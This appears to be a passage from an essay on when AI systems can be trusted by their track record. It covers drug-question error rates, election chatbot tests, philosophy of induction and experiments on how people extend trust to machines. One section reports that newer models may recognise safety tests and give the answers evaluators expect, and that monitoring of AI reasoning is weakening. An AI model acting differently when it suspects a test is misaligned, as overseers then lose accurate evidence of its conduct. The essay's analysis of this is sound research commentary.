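The 3/*n* rule applies in use only if people ask the sort of questions that were in the test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test has 950 questions about common drugs and 50 about rare ones, and the system gets 1% of the common questions wrong and 40% of the rare ones. A specialist clinic then asks it both kinds equally often. The system's error rate would be about 3% on the test but about 20% at the clinic.

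| | Wrong answers | Share of test | Share of clinic's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 1% | 95% | 50% |
| Rare drugs | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | | 2.95% | 20.5% |

The system is wrong in 1% of cases involving common drugs and 40% of cases involving rare ones. In the test, 950 of every thousand cases involve common drugs, so the system makes about 9.5 mistakes on those and 20 on the rare ones, an error rate of 2.95%. At the clinic, where half the cases involve rare drugs, the same system is wrong 20.5% of the time, nearly seven times as often.

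Testers could prevent most of the surprise by publishing separate scores for common and rare drugs, which the clinic could weight by its own mix of questions. But fifty questions about rare drugs are too few for a precise score. If the system gets 20 of the 50 wrong, its true error rate on rare drugs could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 54%, which would put the clinic's overall error rate between 14% and 28%. For a patient who takes a rare drug, the 40% error rate on those questions is a better guide than the clinic's average.

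Separate scores also require testers to think of the right categories. If the system is weak on foreign brand names and the testers never sorted the questions by brand name, the 2.95% will include those mistakes without showing that they involve foreign brand names.

### Seven chatbots before an election

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. In October, about 14% of the answers on voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, were wrong or outdated, according to McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), adds that 5.9% of the answers had errors that could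 mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

The seven chatbots' error rates differed widely. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. A voter who knew only the overall rate would have overestimated Claude and Copilot and underestimated the other five.

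Even a single chatbot's score may depend on how testers access it. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the website that ordinary users see.

Other tests that year gave very different figures, partly because the testers asked for different things. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) describe how The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every U.S. county. The chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in 48% of the time. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reported a study for TIME in which nearly a third of the answers were incomplete or outdated. The news site CyberScoop describes follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which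 the error rates of two models had fallen to zero. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. An incomplete list may contain no false statements, so a tester has to decide whether to count it as an error.

Zagzebski's test requires knowing how well voters would have done by themselves, which none of these figures measures. A chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time might be an authority for a voter who would otherwise go by memory, but probably not for one who would otherwise check the state's election website.

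### Where records run out

A good record on voting questions can also go out of date quickly. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that election rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A chatbot that answered every question correctly in 2024 may repeat the same answers in 2026 and be wrong.

Paaßen and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem. A system is usually considered reliable if it performs well on new cases of the task it was trained for, but people use language models for so much else that this definition no longer works. Paaßen and colleagues think it appropriate to trust a system on the tasks it was trained for and to distrust it on others. This advice is easy to follow with a program that looks for tumours in lung scans, but much harder with a chatbot, because nobody can list the tasks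 that ten trillion tokens of text prepared it for.

An AI system can't build a track record on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as what a drug launched this year will do to people who take it for thirty years. At the other extreme, a program can check each formal proof, so the prover's record hardly matters. Most medical questions lie in between, and testers often have to treat experts' opinions as the correct answers. Such a test can't show that a system is better than the experts. If they are wrong on 2% of the questions, a system that is always right will score 98%, and one that always gives the experts' answers will score 100%.

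Zagzebski's second test of authority might help here because it doesn't require already knowing the correct answers. An authority passes if its beliefs survive my own careful reflection better than the beliefs I reach alone. But developers train language models partly on human approval, which might make them good at producing answers that survive reflection without being true.

Developers also replace their systems. The pharmacists who need 300 working days to check 30,000 answers may find at the end that the hospital is using a newer version. The voting tests show that a newer version can be better, but the old version's record doesn't establish that it is. A chatbot's answers can also change while its model stays the same. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots' mistakes often came from websites with incorrect information, some of it apparently produced by AI. A chatbot that searches the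 web can therefore be right one week and wrong the next, depending on what other people have published.

Finally, a system may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

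A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently as a result. A question about ibuprofen looks much the same in a test as in a chat, and noticing the test won't give a model knowledge it lacks. The risk of a misleading record is greater for conduct, such as whether a system that orders a hospital's drugs takes shortcuts when nobody seems to be watching. Testers can partly avoid this problem by collecting the record from ordinary use, but then they have to be able to see what the system is doing. Developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AISI reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

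### Which new cases are like the old ones

David Hume observed that all arguments from experience depend on similarity. Someone who concludes from a record that the next answer will be right assumes that the next question is like the earlier ones. So a record can support trust in a system that is unlike the user, but only if the new question is like the old ones in whatever ways affect the system's answers.

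Suppose a system has correctly answered a thousand questions about drug interactions, all in fluent English and about adults taking well-known drugs. We could describe it as right about drug interactions, or as right about drug interactions in adults when the question is in fluent English. The record fits both descriptions equally well, but they lead to different expectations when a mother asks in broken English about her young son's medicine. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that any evidence fits endlessly many such descriptions, and that the evidence alone doesn't determine which to rely on for new cases.

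With a human pharmacist, we hardly notice the problem of judging how far a track record extends. We expect her to answer a question asked in broken English as well as any other once she understands it, and to look up the dose if the patient is a child, because we have spent our lives among people and know roughly how they go wrong. Similarity between people therefore helps even an egoist who goes strictly by a pharmacist's record judge how far that record extends. This may be one reason people accept a doctor who has never answered 300 test questions on drug interactions.

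People are likely to make the same judgments about an AI system, and to assume that questions that look alike to a person are alike for the system. Strong reasoning models failed to count the tangled loops, which suggests that this assumption is unsafe.

Random sampling avoids the need to judge which questions are alike. A hospital could choose 300 questions at random from the thousands its staff put to the system last month and have pharmacists check the answers. If they find no mistakes, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate for the whole month was below about 1%. This holds however strangely the system works, because every question had the same chance of being chosen. Arguments from similarity cannot provide such a figure, which is the best reason for preferring a track record.

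The figure, however, is an average over last month's questions. It will apply to next month's only if the questions and the system stay much the same, and they might not if the hospital opens a children's ward or installs an update. A patient on an unusual drug also wants to know how often the system is wrong about patients like them. If the pharmacists divide their 300 answers into ten groups of thirty, a perfect score in any one group supports only the claim that the error rate there is below about 10%. Narrower groups would resemble the patient more but contain even fewer answers. Somebody also has to decide whether to group patients by age, drug or the way they phrase their questions.

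### What training and design can add

People who study tree rings are good at judging where a track record applies. Suppose a researcher has counted the rings of a thousand Swedish pines and got the age right every time. She shouldn't expect the same success in a tropical rainforest, where many trees have no clear annual rings. She can know this without testing her method there, because she knows that a ring marks a season when growth slowed. Since she understands how rings form, she can tell which trees are like the ones she has counted.

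Knowledge of how an AI system was built might do the same job. In 2018 Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a theory of this kind for computer simulations that are too complicated for anyone to follow, and called it computational reliabilism. On their account, people may believe a simulation's results if a reliable process produces them, and four kinds of evidence can show that the process is reliable:

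- **Verification and validation.** Programmers check that the simulation solves its equations correctly, and researchers compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers vary the inputs and assumptions to see whether the results hold up.
- **History.** Researchers look at how earlier simulations of the same sort have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists in the subject judge how the simulation works and whether its results make sense.

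Lange cites Durán and Jongsma's related argument that trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and doesn't necessarily require transparency.

Computational reliabilism requires more than a list of past successes. The equations in a bridge simulation help engineers judge which new bridges are like the ones they have tested. If the steel is the same and the loads are within the same range, the equations should still hold. A language model has nothing comparable, because its developers never wrote a procedure for answering drug questions that they could check the model against.

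They do know some useful things about training, such as that models recall common facts more reliably than rare ones. A tester could therefore group questions by how often the two drugs appear together in the training text and score each group separately. This grouping would reflect a known cause of error rather than just a guess.

Outsiders can seldom do this for a leading model, since companies such as Anthropic publish only summaries of their training data. Post-training may also change which questions a model gets wrong. And researchers learned that frequency matters by testing models, so anyone who applies the finding to a new model is still relying on a track record, that of other models. This objection isn't fatal, since botanists also learned about rings by studying trees. But botanists have had centuries to study trees, while the design of AI models can change every few months.

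Anybody can check robustness. A patient can ask the question again using a brand name, or add that they have a stomach ulcer, and see whether the answer changes when it should and stays the same when it shouldn't. Nick Chater and Simon Myers recommend this kind of probing in an article for Warwick Business School, noting that people already question one another to check for consistency. But they warn that a capable system might pass these checks and still be unreliable. For example, a model that has learned a popular mistake may repeat it however the patient words the question.

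Knowing how an AI system was trained and designed can supply part of the judgment needed to rely on its track record. It may supply enough for a narrow tool that reads one kind of scan, because the developers know which patients and machines the training images came from. It supplies much less for a general chatbot, so testers have to ask it more kinds of question than they would need to ask a pharmacist, and repeat the tests when the system changes.

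The track record may well be good enough for the patient on warfarin, because ibuprofen is a common drug, its danger with warfarin is well documented, and testers can easily check the answer. None of this is true for a patient whose other medicine came on the market last month, and even a perfect score on older drugs would give that patient little reason to believe the system's answer.

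## Experiments on how people extend trust to machines

People who see a chatbot answer one question well usually form a view about what else it can do, and they tend to base it on what they know about people. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people do this. The results don't settle whether people should extend trust this way, since everyone might trust machines for bad reasons and overlook a good one. But researchers can compare what people expect of a machine with how it performs. If reasoning from similarity regularly gives people wrong expectations, that counts against relying on it as a habit.

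Several of the experiments used AI models that developers have since replaced. The models' scores are out of date, but the findings about how people judged the models may still apply.

### How well people think they understand one another

A patient can't see into a doctor's mind any better than into a computer program, yet most people feel they understand the doctor. In *The human black-box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner proposed that people project their own reasoning onto the doctor, imagining how they would make the decision and mistaking this for knowledge of how the doctor makes it. They suggested that people project less onto an algorithm because it seems less like them.

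Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, tested this idea on robots that prepare drugs for intravenous drips, a job hospital pharmacists also do. They first told 200 patients at a Chinese hospital that the robots and pharmacists performed about equally well and that neither cost extra, then asked them to choose between the two. The pharmacists were chosen by 187 patients. On a seven-point scale, the patients' trust averaged 5.07 for pharmacists and 3.95 for robots.

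Part of that gap is reasonable. Two of the four questions on the scale were whether the pharmacists or robots would put the patient's needs first and whether they would admit a mistake. A robot has no motives, so a patient can sensibly give it a low mark on both and still expect it to measure the drug correctly.

To test for the illusion, the researchers recruited 130 people online and asked them to imagine needing a drip. Half read that pharmacists would prepare it, and half that robots would. Participants rated how well they understood the process, explained it in as much detail as they could, and then rated their understanding again.

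| Who prepares the drip | Understanding before explaining | Understanding after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Robot | 3.30 | 3.27 |

Trying to explain what pharmacists do lowered people's rating of their own understanding by 1.14 points, while trying to explain what robots do hardly changed it. Eta squared, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for pharmacists and 0.001 for robots. In a separate experiment, another 130 people took a quiz of three questions about the process, each with three possible answers. They averaged 1.14 correct answers about pharmacists and 0.95 about robots, close to the 1 expected from guessing, but said they understood the pharmacists better (5.24 against 4.41).

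These results are good evidence that people overrate their understanding of pharmacists, as Zerilli and colleagues suspected of human decisions in general. They are weaker evidence that projection is the cause, since people may feel they understand pharmacists because they have often watched them at work. Either way, the illusion does little to weaken Foley's argument, because people can accept that a pharmacist sees and remembers without knowing how the pharmacist fills a drip bag.

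The feeling of understanding is also easy to produce. In a further experiment with 200 people, some read a hospital consent form that explained the process. Among those who would get a drip from a robot, the form raised the average feeling of understanding from 3.72 to 5.19. The researchers estimate that this increase raised trust, although the form did not make the robots more accurate.

### From one answer to the next

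Similarity also affects what people conclude from a machine's past answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 sets, which ranged from law to logic puzzles.

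For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. This is sensible, since knowing about a television comedy is no sign of being good at arithmetic. When people did generalise, they sometimes went wrong in a revealing way. One question described someone with $10,000 of income who spends $8,000 and saves $10 of every extra $100, and asked what follows. Participants who saw a model answer it correctly became more confident that the model could also work out this sum:

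((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The answer to the sum is −3. Anyone who can handle the economics question can almost certainly work it out with a pencil, because schools teach negative numbers years before economics. But Meta's Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the sum wrong. It had learned about both subjects from text, in no particular order. Textbooks are full of questions like the economics one, but that exact string of numbers may never have appeared anywhere. Current models can do the sum, but the same inference still fails elsewhere, as when strong reasoning models failed on the tangled loops in 2026.

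Because of this habit, a more capable model can give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all three subjects. If they ask it 100 questions on each, it will answer 200 of the 300 correctly. Someone who has learned that the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions, and it will answer all of them correctly.

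The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations fitted each model's answers, first for a user willing to rely on a model that is probably right and then for one who insists on 99% confidence. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score for the first user (0.569) and the worst for the second (0.379, against 0.392 for the best). The gap in the second case is too small to support a strong conclusion, especially because a program trained on the survey predicted people's expectations. Still, GPT-4 lost its lead when mistakes were more serious, as they can be for a patient relying on a model.

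In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) explain why people naturally generalise this way. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. A teacher has one answer and thinks each student is equally likely to have written it.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that it was the strong student |
|---|---|
| Hard problem solved | 83% |
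| Easy problem solved | 54% |
| Hard problem failed | 36% |
| Easy problem failed | 20% |

Solving a hard problem is much better evidence of ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy one is the worst sign. But this holds only if the same problems are hard for everyone. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, and did about as well on the problems most people failed as on those nearly everyone solved.

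They then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's performance, and another 222 for predictions about a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the problems that people find easiest and 65% of those they find hardest. These expectations were too high for the easiest problems and too low for the hardest. After seeing one of ChatGPT's answers, participants revised their expectations much as the teacher would.

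How difficult a problem was for humans affected participants' predictions about ChatGPT only half as much as their predictions about people. Still, participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics, rather than making allowance for its being a machine. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people made nearly the same pattern of predictions about people as the others made about ChatGPT.

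In a second experiment, 117 participants could learn from experience. They made sixty choices between a human and an AI system, thirty on problems that people find easy and thirty on hard ones, and found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to choose humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. On ten problems of each kind, this would get about 14.4 right, compared with 13.2 for always choosing the AI.

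For half the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. For the other half, the researchers called it a black box and avoided describing it as if it did anything. In the end, 55% of the first group chose the best policy and 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 73% and 15% of the second group. The groups were small, and the difference in how many chose the best policy is only just statistically significant. But it suggests that a human-like appearance makes people worse at learning from a record even when they can see all of it.

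Judging a machine by its likeness to people can also lead them to trust it too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice on raising children. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while one about baby food is useless and bizarre. Parents who saw bizarre mistakes lost more confidence in Dewey, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable ones. Yet users rated a large majority of Dewey's answers highly useful. The researchers conclude that parents read too much into the bizarre mistakes. That is plausible, though equally useless answers may not predict further mistakes equally well.

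People also expect machines to choose as people do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted how GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Machines that make human mistakes

If people trust what resembles them, they should prefer a machine that makes human mistakes to an equally accurate one that doesn't. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested this in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. They had 305 people judge whether faces belonged to someone over 21, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. They then constructed artificial advisers that were equally accurate on each task but made different mistakes. A human-like adviser erred on cases that most people got wrong,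 and a dissimilar one erred on cases that most people got right.

Another 596 people worked through fifty cases with one of these advisers and saw the correct answers for the first 25. They rated the human-like advisers as more useful, more predictable and about six percentage points more accurate than the advisers that were unlike humans. When the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% of the time if it was not.

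People were therefore more willing to listen to the similar adviser, even though an adviser that makes the same mistakes as its user seldom corrects that user. The dissimilar advisers disagreed with people more than twice as often as the similar ones did, so they changed more of people's answers overall and improved their accuracy slightly more.

People were also better at rejecting wrong advice from the unlike advisers. Based on the researchers' estimates, when people disagreed with an adviser, they accepted its wrong advice about 34% of the time if it was human-like, but only about 12% of the time if it was unlike them. This is plausible because people can easily overrule a machine that mistakes a grandmother for a teenager, but have trouble spotting a mistake that most of them would make. A machine that makes human-like mistakes can therefore seem more accurate than it is.

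### Human manners and displayed reasoning

Companies can make a chatbot seem more human without changing what it knows. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name, a casual style, varying response times and a warm manner, while the least human-like had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

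People found the first version more human and wrote more to it. They didn't rate it as more intelligent or competent, and they entrusted no more points to it in a game with real rewards. More human-like versions raised reported trust among Brazilian participants, and one of them lowered it among Japanese participants, but these differences are uncertain because each version was tested on about a hundred people per country. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) similarly reports that human-like features made AI that helps with decisions seem more human but didn't directly change trust in it.

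Participants in the food chats didn't have to judge whether answers were correct, so the experiment can't rule out that a friendly manner affects patients asking about drugs. But it weakens the common worry that friendliness alone makes people trust machines more. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a human-like appearance caused harm in a different way, by misleading people about which problems to give the machine.

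Many chatbots also display a step-by-step account of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, or a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages people to defer to machines for the wrong reasons. The displayed steps resemble human thinking, so the system seems capable of good judgment. But the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a smaller model may have written the summary. The paper draws on other researchers' studies and reports no new experiment.

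Lack and colleagues don't think that seeming human is enough to win deference. They point out that there are many people nobody would ask to calculate a dose. They call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver", meaning that people defer only if they also think the system knows more than they do. This fits the finding that a friendlier GPT-4o seemed more human but no more competent or trustworthy. It also fits a study they cite, in which a clinician saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

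According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more of a model's answers to be correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, so they believed about 27 false answers in every hundred. People were least often misled when the explanation gave the points for and against the answer. This suggests that one-sided reasons are the bigger problem, though Lack and colleagues want developers to stop offering users reasons.

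People may not examine a model's reasoning closely. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning. Participants' trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Such agreement is a kind of similarity between person and model, but a model trained on human approval can easily produce it.

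### Whether people learn from a machine's record

An egoist would have people judge a machine by its record, not by its manner or its likeness to them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined how well people do this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered thirty questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had been secretly instructed which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, on a question the student was unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer.

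After each conversation the students learned the correct answer. The model persuaded 95% of those it had always helped, 80% of those it had helped half the time, and 61% of those it had misled four times in a row. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the students did learn from the model's record, but not nearly enough. A good record also made students easier to mislead. When the model had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 96% of the students, though this group had only 24 people.

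In later experiments, some students never learned the correct answers. A model that had always misled them then persuaded 48% of them, and one that had always helped persuaded 38%. Without feedback, students' experience with a model didn't help them judge whether to believe it. Most users don't get this feedback either. A patient who avoids ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice and has no bleeding can't tell whether the advice was right, because they might not have bled anyway.

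Jones and colleagues also compared the model with human advisers. With feedback, students accepted the model's answer 83% of the time and a person's 65% of the time. The patients on drips had the opposite preference. The model may have argued better than the other students did, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people trust machines more. But it does mean that a fluent argument can outweigh even complete similarity between adviser and listener.

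### Misplaced similarity or the wrong kind of argument

An egoist can read these results as a warning. Participants who had sixty outcomes to judge from still misread them when the machine seemed human, and others rated advisers as more accurate when the advisers merely shared their blind spots. If people reason this way when researchers pay them to be right, a patient alone with a chatbot is unlikely to do better.

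Foley and Zagzebski could reply that the participants attended to the wrong similarities. BP2 requires similarities that explain why someone is reliable, and neither looking human nor making familiar mistakes does that. The habit works much better between people, who really are alike. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, participants' predictions matched actual performance far more closely for other people than for ChatGPT. That is some evidence for the similarity argument among human beings, the case Foley made it for.

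The reply is a fair defence of the argument, but it doesn't help extend the argument to machines. Nothing in these experiments suggests that people can tell which similarities matter just by using a machine. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people did better when the researchers removed the human likeness and left them with the outcomes.

The experiments are also a problem for an egoist who expects each person to keep their own record of an adviser's accuracy. Students who never learned the correct answers believed a bad adviser as readily as a good one. The patient on warfarin probably won't learn the correct answers either, so somebody else has to check what the chatbot says, and the patient has to decide whether to believe that person.
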